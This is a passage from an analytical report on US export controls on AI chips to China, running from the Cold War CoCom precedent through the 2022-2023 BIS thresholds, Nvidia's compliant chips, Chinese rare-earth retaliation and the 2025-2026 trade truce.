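The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is the closest precedent for using chip controls to hold back a rival's technology. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep computers, telecommunications equipment, advanced machine tools and other goods with military uses from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* compares CoCom with today's controls on China.

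CoCom's export controls probably had a real but limited effect on Soviet capability. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, an authority on Soviet purchases of Western technology, thought that CoCom had "probably" been an important constraint. But the Defense Department later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire foreign technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These estimates came largely from officials with a stake in export controls, and nobody could observe how the Soviet Union would have done without the controls.

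Enforcement was poor. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. CoCom's members granted thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better, and companies broke the rules. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

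*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes Soviet backwardness more to central planning than to CoCom's export controls. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and trying out new technology could make them miss those quotas. When a British supplier told managers at one chemical plant to "open valve A", they made the supplier specify that the operator should use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise. Chinese companies are much better than Soviet factories were at learning from foreign technology, as their success in solar panels and batteries shows. A control that delayed the Soviet Union may therefore delay China less.

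Holding the coalition together is also harder now. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom applied its decisions to all members at once, but the United States now negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese companies have used the delays to stock up. On the other hand, no supplier was as hard for the Soviet Union to replace as ASML is for China.

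Even a short delay can matter more for AI than it did for most Cold War technology. If the speed of Nvidia's chips keeps doubling every 1.43 years, the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a country two years behind would be using chips about 2.6 times slower, and a country five years behind would be using chips about 11 times slower.

CoCom is less informative about whether losing trade makes a rival try harder, because the two blocs had traded little to begin with and the Soviet Union had many other reasons to arm. It does offer some evidence that technology controls don't rule out agreements on safety, at least when both sides fear the same disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arms in 1972, while CoCom's controls were in force. In 1987, the year that American analysts discovered the quieter propellers, the two countries agreed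 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Some American officials wanted to relax controls in return for arms control, though *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that using controls as bargaining chips made them less predictable for companies and allies.

### From war to a technology race

Studies of war measure whether countries fight, and countries can stay at peace while a race between them intensifies. Britain and Germany were at peace for decades before 1914, including the years when they were racing to build battleships. If trade and nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China less likely, the two governments may compete more in technology. The growth of economic coercion that Aizenman and colleagues describe is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that a lower risk of war causes more racing.

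The finding on strategic rivalry applies better to the AI chip trade, because it concerns the hostility that drives a race. But the measure only records whether a rivalry exists, so it can't show how much a given amount of trade would reduce hostility between countries that remain rivals. The trade in Feng and colleagues' study also grew over decades. A year of chip sales under licences that Washington could cancel is unlikely to change Chinese opinion as much.

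Military spending is a closer parallel to effort in an AI race than war is. Bonfatti and O'Rourke cite a 2010 study by Daron Acemoglu and Pierre Yared, which found that countries more open to trade tend to spend less on their armed forces. The commercial peace theory would predict this pattern in a race. But it is only a correlation, and a government that feels threatened may both buy more weapons and close its markets.

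## Export controls and responses from 2018 to early 2025

Between 2018 and early 2025, the United States went from punishing individual Chinese companies to restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to the whole country. China's dependence on American technology may have provoked these controls by giving Washington an easy way to put pressure on China. In that case, less trade in chips during the 2010s would have meant less conflict. But the two governments may already have been rivals, in which case Washington would have tried to hold China back anyway, and less trade would mainly have changed how it did so.

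### China's plans before the controls

China set out to make its own chips well before 2018. In 2014 its government announced a plan to build a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030, covering every step of the supply chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). *Made in China 2025* followed in May 2015. Bown's *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020) says both plans clearly aimed to increase the share of chips used in China that were made there.

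Meanwhile, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. Until May 2020, BIS waived licence requirements for many goods with military uses, including semiconductors, if the Chinese buyer was civilian, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service brief. Chinese factories needed foreign tools to make replacements for foreign chips, so the growing imports don't show that Beijing had accepted its dependence.

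The United States had already restricted a few sales. In February 2015, three months before *Made in China 2025*, four Chinese organisations lost free access to American goods because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed their supercomputers supported work on nuclear weapons, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The 2014 plan came before all the controls described here, so it wasn't a response to them, but it may have helped to provoke them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links the tightening of American chip controls to China's efforts to build its own industry.

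### ZTE, tariffs and Fujian Jinhua

The telecoms company ZTE agreed in 2017 to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping goods to Iran and North Korea and lying about it. The US government also imposed a seven-year ban on ZTE's purchases of American goods, but suspended it on condition that the company complied with the agreement. In April 2018, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) announced that the ban was taking effect, citing repeated false statements by ZTE. ZTE couldn't build its products without American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump let ZTE resume buying American goods in July, after it paid another fine and replaced its leadership.

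The official reason for the ban had nothing to do with AI or a technology race, so the case is little help in explaining what provoked later controls. Dependence explains why the penalty was so severe. Six weeks after the ban, Xi Jinping told China's leading scientists that the country could not get core technologies by buying or begging for them. This was already policy, but Xi now had a vivid example of why China needed it.

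In the same year, the United States put a 25% tariff on Chinese semiconductors, over the objections of its chip industry. China retaliated against nearly $100 billion of American exports in 2018 and 2019, but Bown found that it deliberately spared integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment. The only semiconductors it taxed were simple components that made up 10% of American semiconductor exports to China. China kept increasing its purchases of American chips and chipmaking tools through 2020.

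China's decision to spare chips and chipmaking tools from its retaliatory tariffs is good evidence that dependence restrained it in one respect, since a tariff on chips would have raised costs for its own electronics makers. But Beijing still retaliated against other goods. Sparing the tools also helped Chinese chipmakers expand, so a government determined to become self-sufficient would have made the same choice.

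In October 2018, BIS placed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms can't supply without a licence. BIS said the company's new factory, probably built with American technology, threatened the survival of American firms that supplied the military. Micron, an American competitor, had accused Jinhua of using stolen designs, but a US court acquitted Jinhua of related criminal charges in 2024. After the listing, Jinhua's American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers, and the factory stopped production within months. Beijing protested but took no comparable action against an American company.

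The US government acted because Jinhua, a Chinese company, was about to compete with an American one, which fits the rivalry explanation. But the control worked only because Jinhua still needed American tools. When a country tries to escape dependence on a foreign supplier, its new factories threaten the supplier before they can run without the supplier's help. This gives the supplier's government a reason to act before it loses its leverage.

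### Huawei and the search for leverage

In January 2019, the US Justice Department charged Huawei with stealing technology and helping Iran avoid sanctions. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May. According to Bown, the charges were the legal basis for the listing, but the main worry was the security of 5G mobile networks. American officials feared that China could make Huawei hand over data passing through its equipment, and they had no American maker of such equipment to promote instead.

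The first export controls on Huawei failed because the company could buy chips elsewhere. American suppliers accounted for only 5% of China's chip imports. The US industry association examined more than 50 kinds of chip needed for a 5G network and found that the ban could cause shortages of just three. Washington then extended the ban to foreign factories that used American tools, as Beaumier and Cartwright described. In December 2020 it also put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List.

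After this failure, American officials kept looking until they found leverage in another part of the supply chain, which suggests that they already had a strong motive and that easy leverage was not the main cause of the controls. But the discovery did affect what they did next, because a method designed for one company could then be used against a whole country. Farrell and Newman (2023) argue in *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* that the United States came upon this power without planning to.

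About two weeks after the Huawei listing, Beijing announced plans for its own list of "unreliable" foreign companies. It also tried to secure its supplies. In 2020 Chinese regulators let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and tools. In a trade deal that year, China had also promised to buy more American goods, but Bown thinks the export controls better explain why its chip purchases rose. Self-reliance was central to China's economic plan for 2021–25. China was buying more American technology while preparing to do without it, much like the mixed policy in the trade-expectations example.

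### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China. It would normally refuse licences for the chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS said China was using AI and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

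Three weeks earlier, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States needed as large a lead as possible. His statement is unusually direct evidence for the rivalry explanation. The policy's reach depended on chipmakers' reliance on American equipment. Kevin Wolf, who once ran the American export-control system, told Farrell and Newman that the rules covered every such chip "on the planet" because every factory that could make one used American equipment.

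BIS measured each chip in two ways. It calculated processing performance by multiplying the number of operations a chip could do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip capable of 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores

$$300 \times 16 = 4{,}800.$$

BIS also measured how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. This matters for training large models because developers split the work among thousands of chips. The rule restricted a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second.

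Nvidia therefore had to change only one of the two numbers. It made the A800 by cutting the A100's data exchange rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and leaving its processing performance unchanged. In a statement reported by Euronews (2022), Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the newer H100.

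In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, BIS added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If Nvidia had cut an A100 in half, each half would have scored only 2,496, but its density would still have been 6.0.

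The new limits for data-centre chips had two levels. BIS would normally refuse a licence to sell China a chip that scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Companies had to notify BIS before selling China a chip below those limits that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications.

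| Chip | Data exchange (GB/s) | Processing score | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

Nvidia announced the H20 within weeks. Its score was just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2, so Nvidia didn't even have to notify BIS. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but it kept fast data exchange and high-bandwidth memory, neither of which the 2023 rule limited. That made it much better at running trained models than one would expect from its score, because this work often depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory than on its processing performance.

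Nvidia's wish to keep selling to China thus weakened the controls, but each revision also gave Chinese buyers a reason to expect another. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 to China for about a year. BIS said it gave little warning because a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese companies stockpile tools and parts. Controls that work best as a surprise inevitably create the doubts about future access that Copeland warns of.

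### Micron, gallium and germanium

China was slow to retaliate for the October 2022 rules. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December. In early 2023, it gave five companies, including Huawei and SMIC, privileged access to state-backed research, according to Phenomenal World's *Strategic Interdependence* (2024). In May 2023, China's internet regulator said Micron's products posed serious security risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them.

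As with the tariffs of 2018, China retaliated where it depended least on the United States. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get similar memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix. China took no such step against Nvidia or the American makers of chipmaking tools, which would have been much harder to replace.

Citing national security, China announced in July 2023 that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. China was now using other countries' dependence on it as leverage. In 2022 it had supplied 53% of American gallium imports and 54% of germanium imports. The licence requirement let Beijing slow or stop shipments later without committing to a ban. China announced similar controls on graphite, which battery makers need, three days after the United States revised its export rules in October 2023.

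### High-bandwidth memory and the AI Diffusion Rule

On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking tools, and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. It said it wanted to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. The memory rule also covered South Korean suppliers because they used American technology. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt from parts of the tool rules and, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), were expected to adopt related controls.

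In its December rules, BIS restricted memory that could transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its area. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this limit didn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese companies could still buy an H20 with advanced memory inside, but Huawei couldn't buy the same memory for its Ascend chips. Bown had asked in 2020 whether the United States would do better to sell China most chips but restrict the means of making them. The rules moved in that direction. They kept China buying from Nvidia but gave it a more urgent reason to produce its own memory.

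China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had required licences for antimony exports since September 2024. Antimony is used in ammunition and flame retardants, and China supplied 63% of American antimony imports in 2022. Within a week, Chinese regulators also opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox. The deal had earlier helped China secure chips, and China could now use it to put pressure on Nvidia.

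The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office, to stop China from getting advanced chips and computing power through other countries. The rule exempted 18 close partners, capped the computing power that most other countries could buy, and kept the near-total ban for China, Russia and North Korea. It also restricted exports of the most advanced closed AI models.

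China's commerce ministry protested, but no specific countermeasure followed. China's next mineral controls, in February, came as new American tariffs took effect. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. The same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. The new administration was competing with China just as hard but thought it could compete better by selling more American chips to other countries, so rivalry alone doesn't explain how strict the controls were.

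### What the order of events can show

The dates suggest that Beijing became much quicker to retaliate.

| American move | Chinese measure | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 15 May 2019 | Plan for an "unreliable" companies list, 31 May 2019 | 16 days |
| First country-wide rules, 7 October 2022 | Restrictions on Micron, 21 May 2023 | 226 days |
| First country-wide rules, 7 October 2022 | Gallium and germanium licences, 3 July 2023 | 269 days |
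| Revised rules, 17 October 2023 | Graphite licences, 20 October 2023 | 3 days |
| Memory and tool rules, 2 December 2024 | Ban on three minerals, 3 December 2024 | 1 day |

But the intervals depend on which events one pairs. The Dutch government published its own controls on chipmaking machines on 30 June 2023, so the gallium announcement came three days after a Dutch move as well as 269 days after an American one. The one-day response in December 2024 was almost certainly retaliation, but officials must have prepared it earlier. Its timing shows what triggered the announcement, but not why China had wanted such a measure.

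It is even harder to tell whether the controls increased China's efforts to develop its own chips. Phenomenal World describes $1.7 billion of Chinese chip subsidies in 2022 as a response to American policy, but the main controls came out in October of that year, so they can't explain most of the money. A longer record comes from China's national chip investment fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. If the third round had grown by the same percentage as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan.

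The 2022 controls may have caused the extra 44 billion. But the 2019 round came after the ZTE and Huawei bans, so earlier controls may already have raised the figure used to predict the third round. Chip factories also became more expensive, which could have increased the fund without any American action. Two growth rates are too little data to separate these causes.

The 2018 controls came too late to have caused the 2014 plan, but fear of future controls could have caused it, since Chinese leaders knew that the West had restricted technology exports during the Cold War.

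Official reasons are also incomplete evidence of motive. BIS has to justify its controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy, so it has little reason to mention commercial rivalry. The law also treats American technological leadership as part of national security, which makes security and commercial motives hard to separate. Bradford, Li and Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the American system favours export controls led by the president over large-scale industrial policy, while China's favours state investment. Some of the difference in how the two countries compete may therefore reflect their institutions more than which country depends on the other.

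Comparing cases gives better evidence of what leads to export controls than the order of events does. The United States restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union through CoCom when the two blocs traded little, so rivalry can lead to controls without much dependence. Taiwan and South Korea depend heavily on American chipmaking technology, but the United States hasn't tried to cut them off, so dependence alone usually doesn't lead to a ban. The AI Diffusion Rule is a partial exception, because it would have capped sales to friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. The United States was still worried about China, but its control over the chip supply let it limit sales to countries that weren't its rivals.

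Rivalry was probably the main motive for the controls, and China's dependence made them much more powerful and more tempting to extend. Selling China fewer chips before 2018 would probably not have prevented the conflict. The controls gave China stronger reasons to pursue the self-sufficiency it already wanted.

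## Two-sided leverage from April 2025 to December 2026

China's mineral controls of 2023 and 2024 caused trouble for some American manufacturers, but Washington kept tightening its chip rules. In 2025 China used a chokepoint that affected American factories within weeks. Each government could now do the other serious and immediate harm, so this period is the best available test of whether mutual dependence restrains the two countries.

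### Magnets for design software

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, including an extra 34% on Chinese goods. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) presents the licences as retaliation for American chip controls, but the timing suggests that the tariffs provoked them.

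Some of the seven metals, such as dysprosium, keep magnets from weakening when a motor gets hot, so carmakers can't easily leave them out. In May China exported about three quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. The shortages forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week and threatened factories in Europe too. The licence requirement covered buyers in every country, which gave US allies a reason to want a quick settlement but also to look for other suppliers.

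On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the 2023 export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use.

In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs, which had risen above 100%, and China promised to suspend its other countermeasures. But Chinese officials were slow to approve shipments of rare-earth magnets. Later that month Washington stopped Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens from selling chip-design software to China. Each side was now withholding something the other couldn't replace quickly. In June negotiators agreed in London that China would speed up rare-earth licences and the United States would lift its latest restrictions. By early July, about five weeks after the ban, the software companies could sell to China again.

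This is probably the clearest case of the two governments giving up one chokepoint in exchange for another. But they did so only after the damage had started. Under commercial peace theory, the prospect of such losses should have prevented the dispute. Washington had known about China's hold on rare earths since at least 2010, when China withheld them from Japan, but still seems to have underestimated how quickly a shortage would stop American production lines.

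### The H20 returns at a price

In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would license the H20 after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had included the chip in its deal over magnets, which suggests that China's leverage had changed American chip policy. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) gives more weight to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to a new theory of how to compete with China. As Lutnick described the theory on CNBC, the United States would sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

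These explanations are compatible, and it's hard to say which mattered most. Nvidia had just as much reason to lobby in April, when it failed to prevent the ban, so the magnet shortage probably helped tip the decision.

Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials. According to an essay in Phenomenal World, they told developers to avoid the H20 and use Chinese chips or older hardware, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips. The essay links their anger to the memory of Britain forcing China to accept opium in the nineteenth century. Beijing had reason to object even without the insult, because Lutnick had said openly that the sales were meant to make China dependent. Albert Hirschman's argument about uneven trade explains why a government would refuse such terms.

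In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China, in return for export licences. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export-control law forbids charging for licences. The payment also made little sense as a security measure, since a fee does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

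The government could have collected very little from Nvidia anyway. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is $7.5 million. The deal mattered more for its effect on expectations in China. Between April and August, Chinese buyers saw the H20 banned, then allowed again, and then allowed for a fee. They learned that American controls were negotiable but that no decision was likely to last. Copeland's theory predicts that a buyer with such expectations will keep working on a replacement.

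### The escalation of autumn 2025

Chinese companies on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through unlisted subsidiaries. On 29 September 2025, BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule restricted thousands more companies at once, while the two governments were still holding trade talks.

China responded on 9 October by claiming authority over foreign goods that contained Chinese rare earths, even if these made up only 0.1% of the value, much as the United States had claimed authority over foreign chips made with American tools. Chinese officials would also review, case by case, any exports of rare earths for making the most advanced chips or for research on AI with possible military uses. Phenomenal World wrote a week later that the rules would invite retaliation and could damage Chinese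 businesses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and new controls on software from 1 November.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended its October rules, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule. The broadest Chinese provisions were due to start on 1 December, so they never took effect. Trump also lowered tariffs, and China promised to resume buying soybeans and crack down on chemicals used to make fentanyl.

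Under the truce, Washington kept its existing restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and China kept the rare-earth licences it had introduced in April. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would in practice remove every control imposed since 2023. China's commerce ministry promised to suspend the October measures but made no such claim about the earlier ones. A year later, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated.

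China therefore kept some of its leverage during the truce. A government that approves licences one at a time can delay them without announcing a new measure, and the other side may struggle to prove that the delay is deliberate.

### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing score of the H20, so this was a much larger concession than the one in July.

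The US government would take 25% this time. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on their way to China. As Reuters explains, the government collects this share as a tariff when the chips enter the US. This avoids the constitutional objection to the H20 deal, because Congress can tax imports.

In January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications to export the H200 to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. The new policy applied to chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 met both limits, but Nvidia's best Blackwell chips did not. Exporters had to show that sales to China wouldn't cause shortages for American customers, and they had to have the chips tested in the United States. For each product, they could sell China at most half as much computing power as they sold at home.

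By May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, to buy the chips. But every purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times). In July, Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible even though more companies had licences. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the following weeks.

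Several news reports give an idea of how far Beijing's limits fell short of Washington's. The figures for US licences and mainland deliveries are from Tom's Hardware, and the rest are from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Most of the figures rely on unnamed sources.

| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences, about ten companies | Up to 100,000 each, or 1 million in all |
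| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 10,000 each |

Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. By processing score, the 600,000 chips there equaled about 4 million H20s, so China was giving up a large amount of computing power that it could have had almost at once.

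Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that US rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. According to the commercial peace theory, buyers who profit from trade make their government less willing to disrupt it. China's government limited these imports even though some of the country's largest companies had strong reasons to want them.

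However, Beijing did not impose a total ban. Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy some H200s to train models but should prioritize Chinese chips for running them. This is a sensible way to limit dependence, because Nvidia's advantage is hardest to match in training, and it is easier to switch to another maker's chips for running a finished model. The policy lets AI laboratories use American chips where they need them most and still gives Huawei a large market. It closely resembles the mixed policy in the trade-expectations example.

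These events fit the realist prediction that Beijing would discourage purchases of American chips whatever Washington offered. They also fit Copeland's theory, because Chinese officials had just watched the H20's legal status change repeatedly. Only an offer that Beijing believed would last could distinguish between the two explanations, and Washington has never made one.

The chips in Hong Kong may protect China somewhat against a new American ban, since Beijing could admit them quickly if it expected one. But it's unclear who owns them. In August, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Washington could more easily block delivery of chips that Nvidia still owned.

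### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related chips in the quarter before it announced its halt in November 2026. If the 25% tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million.

That revenue can't have come from most of the chips in Hong Kong, because that would mean a price of only $4,000 each. A year earlier, eight-chip servers had cost about $37,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because the server price includes other parts and perhaps a reseller's profit.

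Beijing's refusal to approve large imports is one plausible cause of the unexplained halt, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to Hong Kong while so many were waiting there. Washington also tightened its chip rules. If Beijing's limits were the main cause, the halt isn't an American cut-off, and more generous US licences would do little to reverse it.

### The truce through 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, but did not resolve the dispute over chips or rare earths. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the May summit led to a joint Board of Trade, which first met, by video, on 13 November. In September the two sides agreed to discuss matching tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (The Straits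 Times, 2026) also lists an American deal on coal imports for 2027 and 2028 and closer cooperation on finance and flights. These agreements may give more companies an interest in good relations, but they do not address the chokepoints.

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension to 10 January 2027. He said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). DesRochers, Kine and colleagues (2026), in *Trump’s do-no-harm summit with Xi*, judged that the September meeting had gained the White House little except time.

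Both governments introduced new restrictions while the truce was in force. In August China tightened export controls on drones and their main components, ordered a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on its countermeasures list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) describes the package as a response to American restrictions on Chinese companies. On 16 November the United States announced a rule on chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted.

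Trump and Xi will have another chance to extend the truce at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December Trump said Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main issue was the conditions the two sides would set for an extension, and that they might negotiate up to the January deadline.

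### Deterrence or delay

The record since April 2025 contains both restraint and escalation. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Introduced by | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | China | Still in force |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | United States | Reversed after three months |
| Ban on design software, May 2025 | United States | Lifted after about five weeks |
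| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | United States | Suspended |
| Wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | China | Suspended |
| Limits on H200 imports, 2026 | China | Still in force |
| Drone export controls, August 2026 | China | Introduced during the truce |
| Rule on overseas data centres, November 2026 | United States | Introduced during the truce |

Those who see stable deterrence can point out that the two governments withdrew or suspended the measures that threatened the most immediate damage. The truce also survived Huang's resignation, heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections and the November chip rule. Even Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China told AsiaOne that holding relations steady was a significant achievement in these circumstances. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said Beijing regards such friction as a natural part of the relationship. If both sides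 expect minor disputes and know that a major one would be ruinous, they may avoid the miscalculation that Farrell and Newman fear.

Deterrence may even help explain the new restrictions. Scholars of nuclear strategy describe a "stability–instability paradox", in which two countries that are confident of avoiding an all-out war feel safer fighting smaller ones. China's August measures targeted drones and a few American organisations but left the October rare-earth rules suspended. Washington tightened the rules for data centres in other countries without reviving the affiliates rule. Each government seems to have looked for ways to press the other without ending the truce.

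Other observers think the two sides are only stalling. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, told AsiaOne that China's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen said Beijing had learned to fulfil its promises step by step, which leaves it something to withhold if Washington takes a harder line. China's insistence on domestic chips for running AI models is part of the same strategy, because each developer who moves to Huawei reduces the damage from the next American ban.

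The United States is also trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. The Defense Department has bought a large stake in the company that runs the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California and signed a ten-year purchase agreement with it. It has also guaranteed the company a minimum price for two of the main magnet metals, which protects it if Chinese producers flood the market. The company plans to open a large new magnet plant in 2028. But ore from Mountain Pass contains mostly light rare earths, while the seven that China restricted in April 2025 are medium and heavy, so the mine will only partly reduce US dependence.

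The truce is also too short to change these plans, because a mine or chip factory takes years to build and decades to pay off. The truce was originally set to last one year and, after a two-month extension, expires in January.

Both views could be right, because a country can be deterred now while it works to reduce its dependence on the other. The danger depends on which country does so first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that either government would gain 4 by using its chokepoint but lose 10 if the other retaliated. Neither has a reason to start. If new mines and magnet plants cut America's loss to 3, Washington would come out ahead by 1 even after Chinese retaliation. Beijing would foresee this and might use its leverage before losing it, much as the rising power in Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model may attack before growing dependence on imports weakens it. If both countries reduced their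 dependence at the same speed, cut-offs would become more likely but would do less harm.

The United States may well end its dependence first, because it can build refineries and magnet plants with existing technology, while China is unlikely to have a working EUV machine before 2030. But the most dangerous years for the United States would be those just before its factories could do without Chinese supplies.

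It's also possible that electoral politics explains more of the restraint than mutual dependence does. DesRochers and colleagues report that Trump's main aim in September was to avoid upsetting the economic relationship before the midterms. The United States became stricter on chips within weeks of the vote, but Huang's resignation came at about the same time and could explain the change just as well. The strongest evidence for the effect of dependence remains the summer of 2025, when the magnet shortage was hurting American manufacturers and Washington lifted two technology restrictions within a few weeks.

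The restraint applied to the use of chokepoints, not to the AI race itself. The administration published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" on the cover, in the same month it agreed to resume H20 sales. Phenomenal World reports that Xi tried to cool AI investment in China during 2025, but because he feared overcapacity and price wars, not because American chips were becoming easier to buy. In 2026, to protect its own chip industry, Beijing turned down most of the H200s on offer. The truce probably made a sudden cut-off less likely, but there is little sign that it made either country try less hard.

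## Renting AI chips through data centres abroad

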